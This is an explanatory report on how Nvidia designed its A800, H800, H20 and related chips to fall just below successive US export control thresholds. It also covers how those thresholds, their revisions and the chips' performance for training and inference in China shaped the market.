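# Nvidia's A800, H800 and H20 and the limits of chip export thresholds

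## The 2022 chip thresholds and the A800 and H800

The A800, H800 and H20 are AI chips that Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, made for customers in China from 2022 onwards. Each is a reduced version of a chip that Nvidia needs a US government licence to sell to China. A chip needs a licence if it meets or exceeds certain published technical figures, called thresholds. Nvidia designed each of the three chips to fall below the thresholds in force at the time, and the government later changed its rules to cover each of them. This raises a question for compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI by regulating access to computing power, about whether a fixed threshold can restrain a product that its maker is free to redesign.

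### Export licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls on dual-use items, meaning goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. Each entry in its Commerce Control List has a code, a technical description, and the destinations for which the item needs a licence. If a product matches the description, the exporter must apply to BIS before shipping it to those destinations, and BIS may refuse. Exporters can usually ship other products without a licence.

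A chip below the thresholds may still need a licence, because other controls depend on the buyer or the use. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains that the Entity List names foreign organisations whose activities may run against US security or foreign policy interests, and that supplying them with listed items requires a licence. End-use controls similarly require a licence for items intended for a particular purpose, such as building a supercomputer in China.

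### What AI work asks of a chip

Chips train an AI model by processing very large amounts of data and adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. In inference, chips run the finished model to answer requests. Both jobs consist largely of multiplication and addition, so arithmetic speed matters a great deal. It is usually measured in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. A TOPS figure means little without the number of bits in each operation, because a chip can typically do twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time.

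Training a large model takes far more than one chip. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), estimates that training took about 250 billion operations per token (a word or piece of a word). A single Nvidia A100 running continuously at its rated 16-bit peak would therefore need about 25 years to process a trillion tokens. The model also would not fit on one A100, because its 671 billion parameters occupy 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an A100 holds at most 80 gigabytes.

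Engineers therefore spread the work over many chips, which have to keep passing intermediate results to one another. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, in gigabytes per second (GB/s). When it is low, the chips spend time waiting. For an idealised case of inference, Zhao and colleagues calculated that communication alone would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second in each answer with 50 GB/s links between devices, and to about 1,200 with 900 GB/s links.

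The 2022 rule put no limit on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads and writes its attached memory. Bandwidth matters most in inference, because a model reads a stored record of the conversation for every new token it generates and does fairly little arithmetic on that data. The chip's arithmetic units can easily process data faster than the memory supplies it.

### From the August letters to the October rule

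On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence, effective immediately, to export to China the A100, then its established data-centre chip, or the forthcoming H100. Nvidia disclosed this five days later in a securities filing, quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate. The government's stated concern was military use, or diversion to military users, in China and Russia.

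The restrictions also affected AMD, Nvidia's American rival, which could no longer sell its MI250 to China but believed that its MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*. Nvidia said in a filing that it could lose up to $400 million in sales, as McGregor (2022) reported in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*. The government soon authorised Nvidia to go on developing the H100 and, until 1 March 2023, to make the exports needed to support American customers of the A100, according to a follow-up filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022).

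In such cases BIS sends an "is informed" letter, which tells a named company that a product needs a licence without any published change to the control list. A letter is quick, but it binds only the company that receives it. Computer manufacturers that built servers around the same chips had received no such letters, as one of them (or someone speaking for them) pointed out in a question to BIS that October. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, would not comment on whether particular letters existed, but said that the October rule now governed (Kendler, 2022, *Public Briefing on Bureau of Industry and Security’s (BIS) rule*).

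BIS had released that rule on 7 October 2022, and its chip controls took effect on 21 October. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule mainly on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and planning, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, and improve calculations used to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons. It also cited the surveillance of citizens and China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces and so makes civilian buyers hard to tell from military ones. BIS would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial, refusing them unless it saw a strong reason to approve.

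Kendler described the aim more broadly, saying that the United States would no longer settle for a relative advantage in foundational technologies such as advanced chips and would try to keep as large a lead as possible. But she also said that BIS had written the measures narrowly, to cover only the most advanced chips then in existence and avoid affecting ordinary trade. Asked how BIS defined artificial intelligence in the rule, she replied that the controls were based on the chip's technical parameters and did not depend on a definition of AI.

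### The two conditions

The parameters are in a new entry on the control list, 3A090. As the Bureau of Industry and Security worded it, the entry covered a chip only if both of these held:

- **Processing:** the chip's TOPS multiplied by the bit length of the operation came to 4,800 or more.
- **Interconnect:** the chip had, or was "programmable to have", a total two-way transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more over all its inputs and outputs, leaving out traffic with volatile memory (the working memory attached to the chip).

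Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 TOPS at 16 bits or 600 TOPS at 8 bits. If a chip's operations give different products, the highest one counts. BIS later named this quantity total processing performance, or TPP. The TOPS figure is the theoretical peak, which BIS assumed to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. Some chips can skip zeros in "sparse" data, which doubles their advertised speed, but the rule counted only dense calculation. For most chips, the datasheet therefore gave enough information to calculate whether they reached the threshold.

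3A090 covered a chip only if it met both thresholds. A chip with enormous arithmetic power and a link of 599 GB/s was outside it, and so was a chip with a very fast link and a score of 4,799. Requiring both fits the narrow scope that Kendler described, since data-centre AI chips differ from others in both calculating fast and working well in large groups. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, meets the processing threshold but has no fast link to other chips, so the 2022 test did not cover it. But the same wording meant that a designer could take a chip outside the controls by lowering either figure.

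Unlike in 3A090, BIS put "or" between the two figures in a lower entry, 3A991, so meeting either 8 TOPS or 150 GB/s was enough. 3A991 carries only anti-terrorism controls, which apply to destinations such as Iran and North Korea. A chip that fell outside 3A090 therefore stayed on the control list under 3A991. An ordinary Chinese buyer needed no licence for it, but sales to listed organisations or for Chinese supercomputers could still require one.

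### How Nvidia fitted the two chips under the test

Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists 312 TOPS for dense 16-bit calculation, which comes to 4,992 when multiplied by the bit length. The 8-bit figure, 624 TOPS, gives the same product. The chip's best 64-bit figure, 19.5 TOPS, gives only 1,248, so it does not affect the result. NVLink, Nvidia's link between chips, runs at 600 GB/s. The A100 therefore exceeded the processing threshold by 4 per cent and met the interconnect threshold exactly, which suggests that BIS set the thresholds with this chip in mind.

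For the A800, Nvidia kept the A100's computing performance and slowed its NVLink connection to other chips. Lenovo Press' buyer's guide *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs* (2023) lists the same 312 TOPS, 80 gigabytes of memory and memory bandwidth for both chips, and describes NVLink speed as the only difference, at 400 GB/s for the A800 and 600 GB/s for the A100. The rule counted all inputs and outputs, so adding the A800's 64 GB/s connection to its host computer brings the total to 464 GB/s, still well below the 600 GB/s threshold.

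The H100 exceeded the thresholds by much more. Nvidia rates its fastest version at about 989 TOPS at 16 bits, which gives a score of about 15,800, with a 900 GB/s link. The H800 had the same score but a 400 GB/s link.

| Chip | TOPS at 16 bits | TOPS × 16 | NVLink (GB/s) | In 3A090 in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
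| H800 | about 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

Nvidia could have exempted the A100 from the rule by cutting its processing speed by 4 per cent instead of slowing the link. To get the H100's processing score under the threshold of 4,800, it would have had to cut the chip's processing speed by about 70 per cent, whereas slowing the link preserved all of it. With the slower link, the H800 needed no licence even though its processing score was more than three times the threshold.

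Nvidia confirmed the A800 on 7 November 2022, after Reuters found Chinese sellers advertising it. The company said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Lee, 2022, *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*). With the second half of that statement, Nvidia addressed the words "programmable to have" in the rule, under which an A100 whose link was slowed only by software would not have qualified. Nvidia would not say whether it had consulted the Commerce Department, but it said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Even if it meant its fiscal quarter, which ran to the end of October, the A800 was in production about two months after the August letter.

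The H800 followed on 21 March 2023. By then the cloud-computing arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, a spokesperson told Nellis and Lee (2023), in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*. The spokesperson declined to explain how it differed from the H100, beyond saying that "our 800 series products are fully compliant with export control regulations". It was a source in the Chinese chip industry who told the reporters that the main change was a link at about half the H100's speed, which is close to the 400 and 900 GB/s in the table. (The Congressional Research Service dates the H800 to October 2022 and gives both chips the same cut, from 600 to 400 GB/s. The Reuters reporting from the time is the better guide to the date, and 600 GB/s was the A100's speed.)

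On 17 October 2023, the government announced a revised rule that dropped the interconnect condition and added a measure called performance density. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2023), filed the same day, named the A800 and H800 among the products that would now need licences. The announcement came a little over eleven months after Nvidia publicly confirmed the A800 and just under seven months after it confirmed the H800. Lenovo had marked the A800 as withdrawn by 26 October.

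### Lawful sales and the word "loophole"

Sales of the A800 and H800 to ordinary Chinese customers in those months were lawful, and the government did not treat them as violations when it changed the rule to cover the two chips. Nvidia was not hiding controlled chips or shipping them under a false label. By contrast, in July 2025 the American software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay about $213 million in penalties over illegal sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015. The Congressional Research Service describes that case alongside the redesigned chips.

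People call the A800 and H800 a loophole, and officials have used the word too. On the eve of the 2023 revision, a senior administration official told reporters that the update was "really focused" on closing loopholes, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*. The complaint is that the chips met the rule's wording but not its purpose. BIS wanted to keep powerful AI computing away from the Chinese military, but its rule covered only chips that reached two thresholds together, and Nvidia supplied chips that fell below one and kept the computing power. Hetzner (2023), in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*, called the redesign "a clever tweak". Nvidia had a commercial reason for it, since China had at times brought in as much as a quarter of the company's data-centre revenue (Fortune, 2024).

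The A800 lost a third of its link speed and the H800 more than half, so Fortune went too far when it also wrote that such chips offered "the same advanced capabilities" as the ones they replaced. Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Lee that the A800 looked like a repackaged A100 built to avoid the restrictions, but he also saw its slower link as a clear downgrade for a data centre that runs thousands of chips together.

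## The 2023 performance density rule and the H20

Nvidia had cut the link speed of the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS removed link speed from its test and added a new measure, performance density. Within weeks Nvidia had samples of the H20, which has far less arithmetic power than the H800 but a faster link and faster memory.

### Why BIS dropped the interconnect condition

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the change in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The agency attributed the removal of "interconnect bandwidth" to public comments, recent technology and its own analysis of how the 2022 rule had affected national security.

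Section C of the preamble to the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), gives the fuller reasoning. BIS wrote that it had kept studying the 2022 controls after they took effect, using published reports, public comments and intelligence. It had learned that certain chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It did not name the A800 and H800, but they fit the description. If a chip with a 400 GB/s link trains models nearly as well as one with a 600 or 900 GB/s link, link speed is a poor way to tell dangerous chips from harmless ones, and designers can easily get around a test that depends on it.

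BIS never stated that last step explicitly. In one reply to a public comment, it wrote that it was keeping the transfer-rate parameter in 3A090, but the revised entry has no such parameter. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft, since the press release is unambiguous. The lower entry, 3A991, kept its 150 GB/s figure.

BIS still considered links between chips important. In the same document, it asked for ideas for chips that it could exempt because nobody could combine them in large numbers. Its example was a closed group of up to 256 AI chips that could send or receive no more than 1 GB/s across the group's boundary. The 2022 rule had allowed any link slower than 600 GB/s. The much lower limit would make it very hard to train a large model across several groups.

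### How the two measures work

BIS kept the processing threshold of 4,800 but defined the score more carefully, because companies had complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning. Total processing performance (TPP) now counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length)

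The formula includes the 2 because each such step counts as two operations on datasheets. A chip that performs 150 trillion steps per second at 16 bits therefore scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800. As in 2022, the calculation uses the theoretical peak for dense data and the bit length that gives the highest score. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a finished chip may contain several. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count, the three-dimensional kind generally used at 16 nanometres and below. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Thea Kendler clarified in November 2023 that the whole area of such a die counts, including its caches (small stores of fast memory), but separate memory stacks do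 not. A maker therefore cannot lower a chip's performance density by adding memory stacks or cheap dies with older, planar transistors.

The two measures together sort data-centre chips into three groups.

| Treatment when sold to China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
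| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |
| Neither | All other combinations | All other combinations |

A chip needs to meet the criteria in only one row. BIS kept its presumption of denial for full licence applications. In the notification tier, the exporter tells BIS about the planned sale, and the government has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence.

CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the processing threshold to 1,600 to stop Chinese companies from building large systems out of greater numbers of weaker chips. By its account, this change alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Performance density distinguishes newer chips from older ones, because modern designs and factories fit more processing power into each square millimetre. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, scores 2,000 on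 a die of 815 mm², a density of about 2.5, so it needs neither a licence nor a notification.

BIS also extended the controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries by CSET's count, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. It would refuse most licences for countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. It would approve most licences for the others, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Companies with headquarters in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery, because BIS had seen reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries.

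### Gaming chips and shared boards

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres never need a full licence under 3A090. Those with a TPP below 4,800 are outside the entry, whatever their performance density, and those at 4,800 or above fall into the notification tier. BIS decides whether a chip is meant for data centres by checking for features such as a socket for a high-bandwidth connection and by looking at how the company advertises it. The 2022 test did not cover Nvidia's RTX 4090 because the chip lacked a fast link, but under the 2023 rule its TPP of about 5,280 meant that a sale to China required prior notification.

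A manufacturer cannot avoid the thresholds by mounting several weak chips on one circuit board. CSET explains that since 2022 exporters have had to calculate both measures at the highest level of integration, up to and including the board. But Nvidia sold servers holding eight H20s, each on its own plug-in module, without a licence, so exporters evidently did not have to add up performance across modules.

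### What density prevents and what it leaves open

BIS introduced density to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together match a restricted one. The H100, for example, scores about 15,800 on a die of 814 mm², which gives a density of 19.4. If a designer divided it into four equal chips, each would score about 3,950, below the threshold of 4,800. Under a processing threshold alone, a Chinese buyer could order four of them in place of one H100. But each chip would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, more than three times the limit of 5.92, and it would need a full licence.

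This protection does not cover chips with a TPP below 1,600. If the designer divides the H100 into ten chips, each has a TPP of about 1,580 and needs no licence, whatever its performance density. Together they have the same peak arithmetic performance as the original. A buyer could use them in place of an H100, but would have to pay for ten boards, the power to run them and the connections between them, and would lose time as the chips exchanged data.

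A designer can also lower performance density by keeping the die large and reducing its computing performance. The definition counts "all die area", so parts of the chip that the maker has switched off still count. A modern chip can therefore have the performance density of an older one, and Nvidia took this approach with the H20.

### The H20

The new rule required a licence for both chips from the previous round. The A800 scores 4,992 on a die of 826 mm², a density of about 6.0, and the H800 has the same score and density as the H100. Both chips exceed the full-licence limits for both score and density. They would have needed a licence even without the density rule, because removing the link-speed condition left them above the old threshold of 4,800. BIS said in its press release that the new density threshold was "designed to preempt future workarounds".

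*Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, on 9 November 2023, just over three weeks after the rule was announced and eight days before it took effect. The analysts had thought the government had closed every loophole. They found that Nvidia already had samples, and they expected mass production within a month. Their estimate was too early for the H20, whose mass production TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) placed in the second quarter of 2024.

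Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 148 TOPS for 16-bit calculation and 296 for 8-bit. Either figure gives a TPP of 2,368. The H20 uses the same die as the H100, and *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB*, on the specifications site EvoKernel, gives that die's area as 814 mm². The H20's performance density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9.

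The H20 does not need a full licence, because its TPP is below 4,800 and its density is below 5.92. It also narrowly misses the notification tier. It is dense enough for the row that starts at a TPP of 2,400, but its TPP is 32 points too low. The row that starts at 1,600 requires a density of 3.2, which the H20 does not reach.

With a TPP of 2,368, the H20 needed a die larger than 740 mm² to keep its performance density below 3.2. A chip with the same TPP on a 400 mm² die would have a density of 5.92 and need a full licence. The smallest die Nvidia could use was therefore nearly as large as the H100's, though the H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

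Nvidia placed other chips close to other limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, the L20 and L2 are modified versions of Nvidia's AD102 and AD104, smaller dies also used in its gaming cards. Nvidia also made the RTX 4090D, a slightly slower version of the RTX 4090, for gamers in China.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Position under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
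| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Full licence |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Full licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Outside; TPP just under 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Outside; density just under 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Outside; TPP just under 1,600 |
| RTX 4090D | about 4,700 | 609 | 7.7 | Outside as a gaming chip; TPP just under 4,800 |

The 2023 rule still reduced the processing performance of the chips Nvidia designed for China. The H800 had kept all of the H100's processing performance, while the H20 lost about 85 per cent of it and has less than half that of the older A800.

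But neither measure included how fast data moves in and out of a chip. The H20 reads its 96 gigabytes of memory at about 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 3,350 GB/s for the H100. With the interconnect condition gone, Nvidia could also restore the link to the H100's full 900 GB/s, more than twice the speed of the H800's. Both speeds matter most for inference, the work the H20 turned out to be valuable for.

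BIS partly addressed memory in December 2024, when it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that gives the H20 its speed. The restriction covered memory sold separately but not memory packaged with a chip like the H20. Senators complained about the omission in an April 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). That month the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed two remedies. BIS could control any data-centre chip packaged with memory that it already restricted, which would reuse existing definitions, or it could add memory bandwidth as a third measure alongside TPP and density, which would be easier to adjust later.

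IFP also argued that BIS could block H20 exports without a new rule, because end-use controls already required a licence for chips bound for a Chinese supercomputer. It calculated that more than about 2,700 H20s at one site would count as a supercomputer. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered about 1.3 million, so they would have needed close to 500 separate data centres to stay within the limit.

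### The April 2025 letters

The government acted on the same concern. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia writes off $5.5 billion in GPUs* (2025) reported from a company filing. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. It cited the risk that the chips "may be used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). AMD's MI308 came under the same restriction.

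BIS imposed the H20 license requirement without changing 3A090. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025) concluded that BIS had sent "is informed" letters, as in August 2022, probably to act quickly and prevent stockpiling while it worked on a new policy. The requirement covered the H20 and any product with comparable memory or interconnect bandwidth, according to Digital Policy Alert's *US Central Government extended order for export licensing requirement for H20 chips*. BIS had restored interconnect bandwidth, a criterion it had dropped eighteen months earlier, and added memory bandwidth.

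Such letters are private, so the exact limit is known only from press reports. CP24's *Nvidia's new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025) puts it at 1.4 terabytes per second for memory, or 1,400 GB/s, about a third of the H20's bandwidth. (In January 2026 BIS included a much higher memory figure, 6,500 GB/s, in a published rule on licence reviews, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains.)

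Nvidia initially expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 inventory and supplies it had promised to buy. It eventually booked $4.5 billion and lost a further $2.5 billion in sales, according to Notebookcheck. By designing a chip for a single market, Nvidia risked the government closing that market after production had begun.

### Chips designed around the memory limit

The government reversed its decision on the H20 that summer, but by then Nvidia was preparing the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip designed to fit under the April limit. News reports also call it the RTX 6000D or the B40. It uses GDDR7, a type of graphics card memory, instead of high-bandwidth memory.

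Reports before the RTX 6000D's launch disagreed about its memory bandwidth. heise online's *Cat and mouse* expected 1,700 to 1,800 GB/s, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* (2025) gave about 1,100. In September 2025 CP24 reported 1,398 GB/s, which is 2 GB/s below the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* found the same figure in several sources but noted that Nvidia had published no formal specification.

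A teardown gives some support to a figure of this kind. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* describes a card with 84 gigabytes of memory and a narrower memory connection than the standard RTX Pro 6000, which has 96 gigabytes. If Nvidia narrowed the connection in the same proportion, by an eighth, the standard card's bandwidth of roughly 1,790 GB/s would fall only to about 1,570. To reach 1,398, Nvidia would also have had to run the memory more slowly, which it had little reason to do except to meet a limit. The figure is therefore plausible, but it is based on press reports.

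Nvidia's best gaming card went through two such redesigns. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* compares the RTX 5090, advertised at 3,352 AI TOPS, with the Chinese RTX 5090D, advertised at 2,375 but with the same memory. These figures are for sparse 4-bit calculation, so the 5090D's TPP is 2,375 divided by 2 and multiplied by 4, or 4,750, just under the gaming threshold of 4,800. But its memory runs at about 1,790 GB/s, well above the April limit, and Nvidia reportedly stopped deliveries after the H20 letter. The next version, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China* (2025), would have a memory connection a quarter narrower. That works out to a bandwidth of 1,344 GB/s.

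## What the three chips could still do

Engineers in China have published enough about their own systems to give a fair idea of how much the H800's slower link and the H20's slower arithmetic held them back. Users of the A800 probably lost the least. An A800 can perform about 780 16-bit operations for every byte it can exchange over NVLink, compared with about 1,100 for an unrestricted H100 and 2,470 for an H800. The A800's link is therefore faster relative to its arithmetic than the H100's, while an H800 is much more likely to sit idle until data arrives from other chips.

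### Training on the H800

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. NVLink connected the chips within each server of eight, and InfiniBand, a slower network, connected the servers. Training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Nearly all of those hours were used in the first stage, when the model processed 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

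V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Much of it consists of separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. This reduces computation, because each token uses 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters. But the experts sit on different chips, so the chips have to send token data to one another. Without countermeasures, they would have spent about as long communicating as calculating.

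The engineers first avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single multiplication across several chips and requires them to constantly exchange partial results. Zhao and colleagues attribute that choice to the limited NVLink speed. The engineers then wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that lets a chip calculate on one batch of data while it exchanges data for another. Each token needs 8 of 256 experts, and the engineers limited those 8 to at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. Finally, they sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form instead of 16-bit, which halved that part of the traffic.

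Some of this work would have been useful on H100s too. The limit of four servers mainly reduces traffic over InfiniBand, which Nvidia had not slowed for China. The slower NVLink made the problem harder, since it is only four times as fast as a single InfiniBand connection, compared with nine times on an H100.

DeepSeek kept its H800s busy during the first stage of training. At 250 billion operations per token, each chip performed about 386 trillion operations per second, or 39 per cent of its 16-bit peak. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s, eleven times as many as V3 took on H800s. Most of that difference arises because Llama's design requires almost ten times as much arithmetic per token. If the two models trained on similar amounts of text, DeepSeek's H800s each did about as much arithmetic per hour as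 Meta's H100s.

The slower link still had drawbacks. DeepSeek did most of its multiplication at 8 bits, where the H800's peak speed is twice as high, so it used a smaller share of the chip's capacity than 39 per cent suggests. It also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (about 15 per cent) to manage communication, although an H100 would have needed some for the same purpose. DeepSeek needed engineers who could write low-level code to do this work. It has published no equivalent run on H100s, so the size of the performance loss is unknown, but it was clearly manageable for a capable team.

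### Reading and writing on the H20

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip uses each parameter it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, called decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For a single user, the chip must fetch the parameters again for every token and performs only about two operations with each parameter. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) shows that on Nvidia's H200, the large multiplications in prefill run at the chip's arithmetic limit, while those in single-request decoding are limited by memory. Training resembles prefill because the text already exists, so the chip can process many tokens together.

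This example uses a model with 70 billion parameters at one byte each, which fits on either an H100 or an H20. The table uses peak speeds from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which lists the H20 beside the H800. The H800 has the same memory speed and AI arithmetic speed as the H100.

| Step | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching all parameters once | 21 ms | 17.5 ms |
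| Arithmetic for one token | 0.07 ms | 0.47 ms |
| Writing speed for one user | 48 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s |
| Reading a 10,000-token prompt | 0.7 s | 4.7 s |

On these ideal figures, the H20 generates output 19 per cent faster than the H100 but processes input almost seven times more slowly. The first figure is close to Patel and colleagues' November 2023 estimate that the H20 would be over 20 per cent faster in inference. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also gives 20 per cent, but only for small batches, meaning few requests at a time. IFP gave the same figure for inference without that condition.

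The condition matters because companies usually serve many users on the same chips. One fetch of the parameters can serve all of their requests, but each additional request adds arithmetic. In the example, the H20 reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295. Above about 44 requests, the H100 generates text faster than the H20.

Measurements of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which share a design, fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues work at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that runs H20s on a very large scale. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a paper on a rival Huawei system, reports DeepSeek's own figures for the H800. The H100 figures come from LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025).

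| Chip | Reading (tokens/s per chip) | Writing (tokens/s per chip) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,060 | about 710 | 4,096-token prompts |
| H800 | 4,026 | 1,850 | DeepSeek's service, excluding stored prompts |
| H100 | about 6,540 | about 2,790 | 2,000-token prompts |

The tests are not strictly comparable. Ant Group's prompts were twice as long as those in the H100 test, and it used only 16 chips for decoding, while DeepSeek used 144. Even so, the H20 was well behind at both processing prompts and decoding. Zhang and colleagues also found that with large batches, decoding on the H20 was limited by arithmetic speed rather than memory.

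The H20 still performs well against much newer chips when serving a single user. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports that H20s remain widely deployed. On a server with eight H20s, each a later version with 141 gigabytes of memory, DeepSeek's V4-Pro generated up to 271 tokens per second for one request. The best reported figure on Nvidia's B300 was 383.7 tokens per second, only 1.42 times as fast. The B300 has about 45 times the H20's peak arithmetic speed at the precisions used, but its memory is only 1.67 times as fast.

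### Why reasoning models made the H20 more valuable

When BIS wrote the 2023 rule, inference was a small part of developing an advanced model, according to IFP. That changed with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which may generate thousands of tokens of intermediate steps before giving a short reply. Nearly all the extra work is decoding. In the example above, 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take just under three minutes on the H20 and about three and a half minutes on the H100.

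Decoding also became a larger part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to good ones. Zhao and colleagues call the speed of generating these attempts a critical bottleneck. Developers also use models to write training data for other models. A company can run both kinds of generation on H20s and keep its faster chips for the arithmetic of updating the parameters. The H20's advantage shrinks here too if the attempts run in large batches.

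The H20 can also train models, but slowly. IFP infers from reports by the Chinese technology company Tencent that it may have trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s. IFP calculates that the training would have taken at least four months on a cluster small enough to stay below the legal definition of a supercomputer.

### Sales

The best figures for A800 and H800 sales are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, assumes that the two chips made up about 20 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip sales until late 2023, because China accounted for 19 per cent of data-centre sales in that period. It uses estimates of sales and prices to calculate that Nvidia sold about 29,000 A800s in the first quarter of 2023, with a range of 22,000 to 38,000. At $12,000 each, they would have brought in about $351 million. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 7,400 H800s in the same quarter,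 when sales of that chip were just beginning.

The H20 sold in much larger numbers. ChinaTalk reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated Nvidia made more than a million in 2024. IFP estimated that roughly a million were already in China in April 2025, and that the pending order for 1.3 million more was worth $16 billion. That implies a price of about $12,300 per chip. At that price, a million H20s would have brought Nvidia about $12 billion in revenue.

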